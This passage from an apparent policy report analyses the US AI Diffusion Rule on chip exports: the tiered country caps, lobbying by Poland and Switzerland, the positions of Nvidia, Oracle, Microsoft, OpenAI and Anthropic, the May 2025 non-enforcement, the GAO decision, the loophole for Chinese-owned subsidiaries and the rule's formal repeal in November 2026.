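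One Polish member of parliament asked whether Washington had imposed the limit because Poland had not yet passed a law to exclude "high-risk" technology suppliers, a term European governments use mostly with Huawei in mind. Standerski (2025) replied by describing Poland's spending on cybersecurity and its agencies' work with the NSA, the FBI and US Cyber Command, but did not say whether the missing law had mattered. It might have, since BIS mentioned suppliers such as Huawei in its conditions for approved data centers, though not in its criteria for the first tier. The first-tier criteria concerned diversion and the country's technology companies, so a strong record against Russian hackers would not have met them.

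Harithas suggests that BIS unofficially considered more than whether a country was an ally. On this account, Washington wanted partners whose reexport controls closely matched its own, and it regarded some close partners in Eastern Europe as diversion risks. That would explain why Poland's appeals to loyalty failed, but BIS never confirmed this account.

The ministry focused on changing Poland's category. Another member of parliament had asked what the ministry was doing to double the cap, and whether it had prepared any control mechanisms to offer the Americans as a guarantee. Standerski listed meetings and planned talks in his reply but no such mechanisms, although security assurances were the only published way to raise a cap.

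Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, said that Trump could easily move a European country to another tier if he had the political will. He thought the Trump administration might use the caps as leverage, for example to get European governments to spend more on defense. Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, doubted that Trump would use the rule to change European policy on American technology companies, because officials concerned with national security would resist trading the rule away.

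Standerski became more optimistic in March. Erling reported for Reuters that Standerski called the Biden decision "irresponsible" but found the new administration "very constructive", and that he saw a big chance of Poland reaching the first tier. Gawkowski had raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris in February. Poland planned to submit formal comments by 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

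### Switzerland and other second-tier countries

Switzerland is outside the EU, so it could not appeal to the single market. Economics Minister Guy Parmelin instead argued that the United States benefited from the advanced research Switzerland did with American chips, Swissinfo reported. Its two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, are leading centers of AI research.

Parmelin, like the Polish ministers, did not know why the United States had left his country off its list of favored countries. In an interview with the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag*, reported by the magazine of the Swiss retailer Digitec, he asked whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow down development in Switzerland. When asked whether an earlier version of the list had included Switzerland, he did not answer directly. He told the paper that he would try to overturn the decision, according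 to Swissinfo.

March-Anzeiger's *Seco engagiert US-Lobbyfirma für den Zugang zu KI-Chips aus den USA* (2025) reported on 8 April that the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs had hired Akin Gump, one of the largest lobbying firms in Washington, to win Switzerland full access to AI chips. The secretariat confirmed the contract but not its cost. The contract became public only because US law requires lobbyists to report such clients, as Swissinfo explained. Hiring a lobbying firm suggests that the Swiss saw their tier as a political decision they could get changed, not as a judgment on their export controls.

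Countries outside Europe with large data-center plans, such as Malaysia, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, had more immediately at stake. BIS put them in the same group as Israel, Singapore and Yemen, and Harithas suggests that its reasons varied. The Gulf states had become major investors in AI but remained outside Western intelligence sharing. India was building close ties with Washington but had a history of nonalignment, and American officials saw parts of Southeast Asia as a route for diverted chips.

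These differences made it unlikely that one remedy would suit every country. A promise to improve customs checks might have helped Malaysia, but India could not change its diplomatic history. The Gulf states had money to invest in American AI, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates each reached agreements with Washington in May 2025. Portugal had no comparable plans. Hmaidi told Davies that Portugal would not be buying big data centers yet but might be in five years, and she called it short-sighted to rank countries by their current use of AI.

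### Whether the rule pushed countries toward China

The rule changed almost nothing about direct chip sales to China, because BIS had applied a presumption of denial to those license applications since 2023. China stood to lose more from the new controls on chip exports to third countries, where its companies had been buying them, and on the weights of closed models.

Critics in the United States argued that the rule would help China. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned that it would cede "strategic markets to our competitors" (Fortune, 2025). In an April letter to Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, seven Republican senators said they expected countries to turn to cheap, unregulated Chinese substitutes or build their own technology, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions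 threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) reported the same warning from industry experts in Poland.

Poland, Switzerland and the European Commission spent the four months between the framework's publication and its rescission asking for more access to American chips. This is weak evidence of how they would have responded in the long run, because the new license requirements never applied and no country had reached its cap. A government with a good chance of getting the rule changed also had little reason to look for another supplier.

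China could not have supplied many chips anyway. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year and would deliver most of them within China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Davies reports that Microsoft alone bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, in 2024. Kessler was defending export controls, so he had an interest in giving a low figure, but even twice that output would have left little for Poland or Malaysia.

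Eitel similarly doubted that buyers would switch soon, telling Fortune that earlier American controls on chipmaking equipment had held back China's industry. Rhodium Group was less sure that the controls would keep holding it back. It cited reports that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, had raised the share of usable Ascend chips from 20 to 40 percent in a year. SMIC could keep improving as long as Dutch and Japanese toolmakers serviced its machines, and the Dutch and Japanese governments had refused to stop them. The rule placed both countries in the first tier, which gave them unrestricted access to chips without obtaining the export control that mattered most to China's capacity.

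Buyers could turn to Chinese AI models much sooner than to Chinese chips. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January, a week after the White House announced the rule, and a company in any second-tier country could download the model and run it on the American chips it already had. Harithas expected second-tier countries to reduce their dependence on Washington mainly by building a modest set of their own technologies, partly from open models, rather than by siding with China. Poland's plan for its own language model was an early step of that kind, but the Polish government had announced it two months before the rule.

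## How chipmakers, cloud companies and AI laboratories reacted

American companies would have had to apply for the licenses, count the chips and turn customers away. Nearly all the large ones that took a public position wanted changes, but they objected to different parts of the rule, and each company's position fitted its business. Nvidia, which sold chips almost everywhere, and Oracle, which sold cloud services abroad, opposed the whole rule. Microsoft and OpenAI wanted to keep parts of it. Anthropic, an AI laboratory that sold access to its models, asked the government to keep and tighten the rule.

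### The speed of the rulemaking

BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule, skipping the usual step of publishing a proposed rule and collecting comments. In SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), a letter sent to the White House on 20 December, technology associations expressed "profound concern" at reports of the draft. On the day of the announcement, business groups complained to President Biden in NFTC's *Association Letter on Export Controls to POTUS* (2025) that BIS had consulted neither industry nor academics. John Neuffer objected to the timing, days before a change of president, in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025).

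Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of Oracle, wrote three blog posts against the rule in seven weeks. In the third, *America Last* (2025), he asked the Trump administration to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposed rule, arguing that "there is no AI crisis that can't wait 90 days."

The usual defense of issuing export controls quickly is that buyers stock up when they see a restriction coming. According to Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Chinese companies ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, worth $16 billion, before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. But BIS gave exporters four months to comply with the framework, which also gave a buyer in Malaysia time to stock up, so it could have spent those months consulting on a proposal and lost little.

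Consultation might also have improved the drafting. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that "ultimate consignee" already had a legal definition in exporting, the party abroad that receives the goods. For small orders, BIS used the term to mean the buyer's ultimate parent company. The treatment of every buyer depended on the word "headquartered", which the association also asked BIS to define.

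Glueck's posts also show that BIS was still changing the text late in the process. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), written eight days before the announcement, he described a draft with 20 favored countries and a 60-day wait before it applied. The published rule had 18 favored countries and a 120-day wait. Glueck wrote in February that BIS had dropped Switzerland and Poland. If he was right, BIS had ranked both among its most trusted partners until shortly before publication, which makes its failure to explain their exclusion harder to defend.

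### Limits on sales

Nvidia had over 80 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, according to Fortune (2025), so capping other countries' purchases largely meant capping its exports. In a statement on the company's blog on 13 January, Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass", accused the government of trying to "rig market outcomes", and argued that controls on technology already found in gaming PCs would do nothing for security.

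The argument about gaming PCs was weak because, in most of the world, the rule's exception for chips not designed for data centers covered the fastest gaming cards.

Finkle had a stronger case on sales, although the likely loss is hard to estimate. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to suffer in the medium term because the rule would reduce Chinese companies' access to its chips. Some of the sales at risk were therefore ones BIS meant to stop. The rule would also have shifted sales from local buyers to Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips and can bargain harder over price.

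Glueck made a larger claim in January, that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 percent. That is hard to believe because most existing and planned AI data-center capacity was in the first tier, mainly in the United States, according to Patel and colleagues.

Microsoft objected to the caps' effect on its cloud business. In a February 2025 blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, its president, Brad Smith, listed nine second-tier countries where Microsoft and other American companies had significant data-center operations: Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A week earlier, in Warsaw, he had announced a $700 million expansion. He argued that customers choose a cloud company partly on whether it can supply them in later years, so a cap could cost Microsoft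 sales long before anyone reached it.

Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. The requirement that American companies with universal status keep half their computing power at home would therefore have affected it little. But the limits on second-tier countries (25 percent of a company's total for all of them together and 7 percent for any one) threatened its plans.

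Glueck called these percentages "market allocation" and tried to show that they would leave most of the world without American chips. Dividing 25 by 7 gives about 3.6, and he concluded that the limits effectively reduced the second tier's 143 countries to three and a half. But the division gives only the number of countries in which a company could reach the 7 percent limit. A company with a million H100-equivalents could instead have put 5,000 in each of 50 countries.

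His better argument about the percentages is that they let a company send more chips abroad if it installed more in the United States, for any purpose. A cluster of 50,000 chips in Brazil is equally dangerous whether its owner has half a million chips in Virginia or five million. The percentages make more sense as a way to keep most computing power in the United States than as a limit on dangerous clusters.

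Oracle expected to be eligible for universal status, since Glueck named it alongside Google, Amazon and Microsoft as a company that would have to apply. He rejected the suggestion that the rule protected American cloud companies from foreign rivals, writing that "we don't need a ride". Oracle's cloud business was much smaller than those of the other three, so limits set as a share of a company's chips would have allowed it fewer chips in each country.

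The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar argument for cloud companies smaller than Oracle, warning that universal status would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large providers. Smaller companies could have applied for national status, with its fixed and much larger ceilings, but they would have had to meet the same security standards with fewer staff. Patel and colleagues agreed that the rule favored Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and called it "regulatory capture". They expected the largest of the newer companies that rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and the Emirati company G42, to manage with first-tier sites and licenses. On that view, local operators in the second tier and companies smaller than CoreWeave and G42 were most at risk.

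### Paperwork and security standards

The companies disagreed most over the security conditions. Smith wanted to keep them and give BIS more money to administer them. He praised the provisions that limited advanced chips to certified data centers and barred adversaries from using AI services at those sites. Microsoft already met the FedRAMP High security standard in the United States. If the government had dropped the caps but kept the conditions, Microsoft could have built as much as it liked in Poland or India, while local competitors would first have had to pass an unfamiliar American audit.

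Glueck, whose company had also been through FedRAMP High, called the process "not for the faint of heart". He argued that almost none of the world's commercial data centers met the standard or had any reason to, because the government designed it for its own data. He also pointed out that one FedRAMP High control requires the data center to be under US jurisdiction, so no foreign site could comply in full. BIS presumably did not mean to apply that control, since the program existed to approve sites abroad.

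In its March submission to the White House on AI policy, OpenAI (2025) estimated that FedRAMP approval, needed to sell AI to federal agencies, took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial standards. Although BIS had promised to decide on universal status within 30 days of a complete application, a company starting from nothing might therefore have needed more than a year to prepare its sites.

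Google asked the government to avoid "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", according to the law and policy site Just Security.

Chipmakers objected more to the paperwork on individual sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that companies using the manufacturing exception had to keep records of transfers between their own subsidiaries, which other license exceptions did not require. It also said that a foundry making chips for a designer that BIS had not approved could not have filled in the license form, because the form required the chips' TPP and the foundry could not rely on the designer's specifications.

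TechNet, another technology trade association, made a less convincing objection in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said that exporters would have to add up global sales, including those of foreign competitors, but BIS had promised to keep and publish the running total for each country, and buyers had to certify their own totals for small orders.

### Whether to keep the tiers

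Few of these companies and associations objected to treating countries differently. Glueck accepted that the government should ban sales to the 23 arms-embargoed countries but criticized how it had sorted the rest, noting that the rule put Yemen in the same category as Israel. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to use its existing country groups, especially the friendly states in A:5 and A:6, because exporters already knew them. It also complained that BIS had not explained why more than twenty NATO members were in the second tier. The complaint was fair, although the correct number was 19.

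TechNet listed "a country approach rather than end-use approach" among the rule's good features, along with the exceptions for first-tier buyers, manufacturers and small purchases. Sellers can check a buyer's country more easily than they can predict how the buyer will use a chip in two years. But TechNet wanted to replace the caps with security agreements between governments and to drop the distinction between open and closed models.

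OpenAI proposed the most detailed revision. It would have kept three tiers but changed the criteria:

- The first tier would take in countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and presented a low risk of diversion.
- The second tier would hold only countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach the third.
- China and other arms-embargoed countries would remain in the third.

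OpenAI also wanted to abolish the country caps, coordinate foreign bans on Huawei chips, and give second-tier countries a published path to the first tier. In exchange, data centers in the first tier could have faced their own security requirements, including that they use no Chinese equipment and be controlled by a company headquartered in the first tier. BIS already required buyers using License Exception AIA to have their headquarters in the first tier, but it had not banned Chinese equipment at their sites.

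Under these criteria, a government that censors its citizens but has never let chips leak to China fits neither the first tier nor the second. The Gulf states would have raised this problem immediately, because they are not democracies and wanted very large data centers. A "commitment" to democratic principles in the use of AI might have been flexible enough to admit them.

OpenAI was open about its commercial reasoning. It defined the total market as every country except China and its few allies, and it wanted policy to enlarge the part of that market that would prefer to build on American AI. Because OpenAI sells a chatbot and an API, it gains customers with each country that builds on American systems, and much less from a rule that keeps chips scarce abroad.

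### Anthropic's support and Nvidia's answer

Anthropic "strongly supports" the rule, it told BIS on 29 April 2025. It wanted the government to keep the 15 May compliance date even while it considered amendments, and to strengthen the rule in several ways. Besides more money for enforcement, it asked for:

- a lower limit on the orders that second-tier buyers could place without a license, then 1,700 H100s a year, at a level that the four departments on BIS's review committee would work out;
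- a way for countries with strong data-center security and export controls to move to a better tier;
- agreements with countries at high risk of smuggling before they could host data centers of more than 50,000 American chips.

Under the published rule, an American company with universal status did not need its host government's cooperation. Anthropic's third proposal would apparently have required it for the largest sites.

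Anthropic argued mainly that computing power is the chief constraint on Chinese developers. It cited Epoch AI's finding that American laboratories had increased their training computation fivefold a year since late 2021, while Chinese laboratories had increased theirs threefold. Anthropic credited export controls with some of the slowdown, but the first controls on AI chips came in October 2022, after the slowdown had begun, so they cannot have started it. Anthropic also calculated that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, did half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's GB200.

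Anthropic also made an industrial argument, that chips and power equipment were too scarce to build large data centers both in the United States and overseas in the near term. Without limits, it argued, foreign subsidies would draw the construction abroad, and within three to five years the country might depend on foreign data centers. Anthropic described the caps as designed to keep construction in America and in the hands of American firms, a reason BIS had not given for them. It also had an interest in that outcome, because American laboratories could not get all the computing power they wanted, and chips that Malaysia could not buy might have gone to their suppliers instead. Anthropic sold neither chips nor data-center space, so the caps would have cost it no direct sales.

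Anthropic cited press reports of smuggling that were of uneven value. In one, smugglers sent 53,000 banned American chips to China through a South Korean company for $12 million. At about $230 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, these cannot have been advanced AI chips. Anthropic also mentioned processors hidden in a false pregnancy belly, but the article it cited was about more than 200 Intel processors for ordinary PCs. The best evidence was a Singapore case in which, by Anthropic's account, prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to move servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Under the small-order exception, ten shell companies could have bought that much in one year without a license, which is a good reason to lower the limit.

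Nvidia responded to Anthropic on 1 May, when a spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about electronics smuggled in baby bumps or "alongside live lobsters", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) described the response as a public rebuke. It was unusual because AI laboratories depend on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia was right that an eight-chip server does not fit under a dress, but single graphics cards are easier to hide, and Anthropic had cited a press report of drivers caught with Nvidia cards among lobsters. Nvidia's statement did not address the Singapore case.

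### The public docket

The Bureau of Industry and Security had recorded 67 comments on the rule by 17 May 2025, two days after the deadline. That is a small number for a worldwide license requirement, but it is a poor measure of opposition because one association could speak for thousands of companies, and several of the main critics also published blog posts or wrote directly to officials.

DIGITALEUROPE, which represents more than 45,000 businesses in Europe, also filed a submission in the docket, on 9 May. It urged Washington to abandon the previous administration's approach, but specifically asked for the whole EU to be placed in the first tier. Its members would have gained more from moving to the first tier than from a repeal followed by a new restriction.

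Researchers and think tanks wrote more about AI models than about chip sales. The libertarian Cato Institute argued that American developers need users around the world because they learn from usage data. This is a weak argument against the control on model weights, since a developer can serve foreign users and collect their data without sending a copy of the model abroad. In a comment posted on an online forum, Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester who had led development of medical imaging systems, called the threshold of 10^26 training operations misguided. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was among the rule's supporters. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy based its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* on the premise that countries able to deploy advanced AI widely would gain a strategic edge.

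Most of the critics had asked for a revision, but the Commerce Department abandoned the rule without removing it from the regulations. A month later, Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association complained of "a fair amount of regulatory uncertainty", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

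## From non-enforcement to repeal, May 2025 to November 2026

The uncertainty came from the way the Commerce Department dropped the rule. BIS had to publish a new regulation to remove it from the EAR. In May 2025 the department announced that BIS would do this later and would not enforce the rule in the meantime. The promise not to enforce it lifted the threat of a penalty, at least for a while, but the rule's requirements remained law until BIS published the repeal eighteen months later, on 19 November 2026.

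### The announcement of 13 May 2025

BIS's press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) came out two days before exporters had to comply. In it, the department argued that the new requirements would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". In an earlier statement quoted by Jenner & Block, BIS had called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

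Companies and foreign governments had been making these complaints since January. "Downgrading" fairly described what happened to Poland and Switzerland, but was less accurate for Saudi Arabia, which already needed licenses. The department did not discuss BIS's original worry about very large clusters in places with weak security. It evidently still worried about diversion, because BIS issued three guidance papers the same day, on Huawei chips, Chinese AI training and smuggling.

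Kessler, as head of BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS also planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and to issue a replacement, but gave no date for either.

Readers of the announcement and its coverage could easily conclude that the rule had already been repealed. The web version of the press release stated that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while a PDF dated a day earlier stated that it had "initiated" one. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department "has rescinded" the rule. The law firm Akin's client alert, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), used the same verb in its title, though its first sentence correctly stated that Commerce had only begun the repeal.

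### A rule still on the books

The Diffusion Rule changed the text of the EAR in January 2025, and those changes stayed in place when BIS stopped enforcing the rule. On 15 January 2026, a year after publishing the rule and while enforcement was still suspended, BIS amended part 742 of the EAR in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). That part contained the worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips, which was still there in April 2026.

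BIS tried to repeal the rule sooner. In the government's spring 2025 list of planned regulations, BIS said it intended to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issue "a more streamlined framework". BIS submitted a final rule for White House review on 26 February 2026, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security regulation. BIS withdrew the final rule on 13 March, the blog reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

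BIS gave no public reason for the withdrawal. It had planned the repeal and the replacement together, so a disagreement about the replacement may have held up both. BIS could have repealed the Diffusion Rule separately in May 2025 without first publishing a proposal, the same way it had issued the rule.

The table shows how the suspension affected three sales that a dealer might have made in late 2025, each of H100s or faster chips.

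| Sale | Text of the EAR | Rules before January 2025 | What BIS would enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chips to a Polish cloud company | License | No license | No license |
| 1,500 H100s to a Saudi university | No license, under the small-order exception (LPP) | License, approval presumed | Unclear |
| 5,000 chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | License, denial presumed | License, if the seller knew of the Chinese parent | Unclear until 31 May 2026, then license |

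Only the Polish sale was straightforward. The Saudi sale was difficult because the Diffusion Rule had loosened some controls while tightening others. An agency can choose not to punish people who break a prohibition, but it is unclear what it means not to enforce a permission. If the suspension covered the whole rule, the university had lost the exception for small orders and its supplier needed a license again. If it covered only the new burdens, the exception was still available. A cautious supplier would have applied for a license. Morrison Foerster later wrote that there had been "a lack of clarity" about which parts of the rule remained valid.

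### The Government Accountability Office's decision

On 19 November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the May announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The 1996 act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule. If a disapproval becomes law, the rule has no force.

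GAO asked Commerce for its views in December, received them on 30 January 2026, and published its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on 12 May. GAO treated the planned repeal and the order not to enforce as separate matters.

GAO agreed with the Commerce Department on the repeal. Commerce had explained that it had only begun the repeal process and that the Diffusion Rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process was complete. GAO therefore found no final action for Congress to review.

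Commerce made a similar argument about the order not to enforce, which it described as a way of telling the public how it meant to use its discretion. It relied on a test federal courts use to decide whether an agency's action is final enough to sue over. GAO answered that the test was about private lawsuits and did not limit what Congress could review. BIS had not presented the order as a draft or asked for comments on it. Kessler had given the instruction, and that decision was complete even though the repeal was not.

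Most of the dispute was about the act's exemption for rules about an agency's own procedures that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. Commerce cited two immigration policies that GAO had found exempt because the immigration laws, and people's rights under them, stayed the same. In one case, the Justice Department had decided to prosecute everyone who crossed the border illegally. In the other, the Department of Homeland Security had ended a program that returned some migrants to Mexico while they waited for hearings.

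GAO found that Commerce was acting as if it had already repealed the Diffusion Rule, so its obligations no longer had any practical effect, even though the rule, too, was still in the regulations. GAO thought a closer comparison was a press statement in which the federal regulator of credit unions had dropped a duty to report income from overdraft fees. GAO had treated that statement as a rule in January 2026. Commerce had also undermined its own case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

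A 2024 decision about student loans was harder to distinguish. The Department of Education had announced that for twelve months it would not treat borrowers who missed payments as in default or report them to credit bureaus. GAO had found that policy exempt because payments stayed due, interest kept accruing, and the penalties would return. Exporters' obligations under the Diffusion Rule also stayed in force on paper, but Commerce never intended to start enforcing them. That seems a sound reason for treating the two cases differently, though it makes the outcome depend on what an agency says it intends. An agency that suspended a rule one year at a time might avoid the requirement.

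### What changed after the decision

Under the act, the order not to enforce could not take effect until Commerce submitted it to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO later confirmed that BIS had not submitted it, and BIS did not say whether it would. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May.

The practical effect was small. GAO cannot make BIS enforce a rule, as Matt Rosenbaum and Manny Levitt of the law firm Holland & Knight pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Congress could have struck down the order only with President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and doing so would not have forced officials to bring cases.

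The decision did affect how lawyers assessed the risk of past and future sales. Pillsbury advised exporters that the Diffusion Rule was legally in effect and that no valid action had exempted them from it. BIS has five years to bring a case over an export violation. If a dealer sold 5,000 H100s to the Polish company without a license in September 2025, BIS could in principle act until September 2030, after a new president takes office in January 2029.

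The dealer's customers also faced legal risk. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to use, service, resell or otherwise deal in an item if they know that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. A contractor that repaired the Polish company's servers could therefore have violated it.

A case like this seems very unlikely, because the dealer could say it relied on a public instruction from the head of BIS. Pillsbury thought companies could arguably make that defense. The defense would be much weaker for a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary.

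### Whether Chinese-owned buyers abroad still needed a license

BIS introduced the headquarters rule in November 2023 in section 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls on particular users and uses. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule kept the requirement there for the somewhat weaker data-center chips in category 3A090.b, but moved it to section 742.6 for advanced AI chips and made it part of the worldwide license requirement.

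The move made sense while every buyer outside the United States needed a license or an exception, because a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers was redundant. But in May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, and no other paragraph required a license for an advanced AI chip because the buyer had a Chinese parent. This mattered most in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where the older rules required no license for ordinary buyers.

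Some people concluded that Chinese companies could buy freely there. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called it "a HUGE problem" in a social media post quoted in a Reuters report, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, published by The Standard. He said the loophole had let overseas subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300, without a license. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* described such purchases as legal. Kessler's instruction supported this reading because it covered the AI Diffusion Rule with no exception for older requirements inside it.

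BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), saying it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad. It reasoned that its promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not cover this requirement, which was older than the rule. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023".

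BIS had the better legal argument. The text of section 742.6 still required a license, so a seller could claim at most that the government had promised not to punish the sale, which does not make the sale legal. The other reading also led to the absurd result that a dealer would have needed a license to sell a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia a weaker 3A090.b chip, which the old section still covered, but not a Blackwell. The May 2025 press release also supported BIS, since in it the department had complained about "new requirements" and promised to keep American technology away from adversaries.

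BIS was nevertheless largely responsible for the confusion. In 2026 it described its earlier announcement as a promise not to enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements", which is narrower than what Kessler had ordered. One more sentence in the 2025 press release would have settled the matter, but BIS took more than a year to clarify it. Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the clarification came only after a paper about the loophole had circulated in Washington.

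### How many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought

The evidence that sellers used the gap is suggestive but thin. The Reuters report in The Standard cited one unnamed source in the chip industry, who put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. Even 200,000 B200s would have about nine times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule would have licensed to Malaysia over three years. But such an estimate depends on knowing who owned each buyer, which sellers may not have checked.

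Other reports mostly described suspicions. The Next Web reported officials' concern that companies such as Alibaba had been able to buy Blackwell systems through overseas subsidiaries. Asia Times described companies routing purchases through units in Singapore and Malaysia. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, more cautiously called the gap a "potential loophole" that Commerce itself had created.

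The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favors tighter controls, inferred from the guidance that sales had taken place. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), it noted that BIS had let data centers keep using chips they already had, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had bought any. The inference is reasonable, although BIS may simply have been cautious. The institute also pointed to a surge in purchase orders from Southeast Asia, but American cloud companies and local firms were also building there. It acknowledged that the number of chips sold to Chinese firms was unclear and asked Congress to investigate.

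The institute also claimed "clear evidence" that companies in China's military-industrial base had gained computing power. Its main support was a *New York Times* report that the Chinese military had tried to buy Nvidia chips before and after the United States restricted them. These attempts show demand, but not that any of the chips came through foreign subsidiaries during this period.

Not every chip sold this way would have added to the computing power Chinese developers could get, because until November 2026 they could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company that owned them. Owning the chips gave them more control and a supply that no rental company could cut off, and it may have been cheaper for a company planning to run a large cluster for years.

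### What sellers and data centers risked

Hogan Lovells warned that BIS could now pursue these sales on a strict liability basis, meaning without proving that the seller intended to break the law. Sellers may have been worse off than in 2023, because Section 742.6, on which BIS based its 2026 guidance, lacked the original rule's condition that the seller knew about the buyer's parent. A dealer deceived by a shell company might therefore have broken the new form of the "preexisting" requirement but not the original.

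Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, another law firm's alert, said companies might have violated the rules inadvertently because the whole industry was confused. BIS had ended its guidance with a reference to its procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation in the hope of a lighter penalty. Greenberg Traurig took this as a possible sign that BIS expected exporters to review past sales. Reporting was awkward for a company that had sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary in good faith, because it meant conceding that BIS's reading of the rules had been right all along.

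BIS was more lenient with data centers. "Until further notice", "bona fide operators" who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie read this as relief from General Prohibition 10, which would otherwise have made it risky to keep the machines running. BIS did not define a bona fide operator, and the listed activities did not include buying more chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies instead wanted BIS to start taking away Chinese firms' access to chips they had bought unlawfully.

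Sellers also had to find out who owned their customers. Baker McKenzie noted that BIS had never settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, and that the guidance made the question harder by using the term in both the singular and the plural. If a Chinese company and a Malaysian company each own half of a data center in Johor, a seller cannot tell from the guidance whether it needs a license. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, recommended tracing each customer's ultimate owners.

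On 17 June BIS added an answer to *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), confirming that the guidance covered the chips, the computers listed alongside them, and equipment that contained the chips but had other classification codes. Otherwise a seller could have avoided the license requirement by putting the chips in a differently classified server.

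### The formal repeal

The Commerce Department announced a repeal of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not carry it out then. BIS removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, as part of an interim final rule on remote access to chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the new rule as formalizing the rescission. BIS used the same fast procedure that business groups had criticized in January 2025. BIS (2026) did not mention the repeal when it announced the new rule.

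For future sales, the repeal ended the conflict between the text of the EAR and BIS's enforcement policy. A repeal does not normally excuse earlier violations, so the five-year limitations period for earlier sales to Chinese subsidiaries kept running. In the new rule, BIS also made statements about the legal status of older data centers that had served Chinese customers remotely. Morrison Foerster called these statements "contestable".

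## The May 2025 guidance on Huawei chips, Chinese AI training and smuggling

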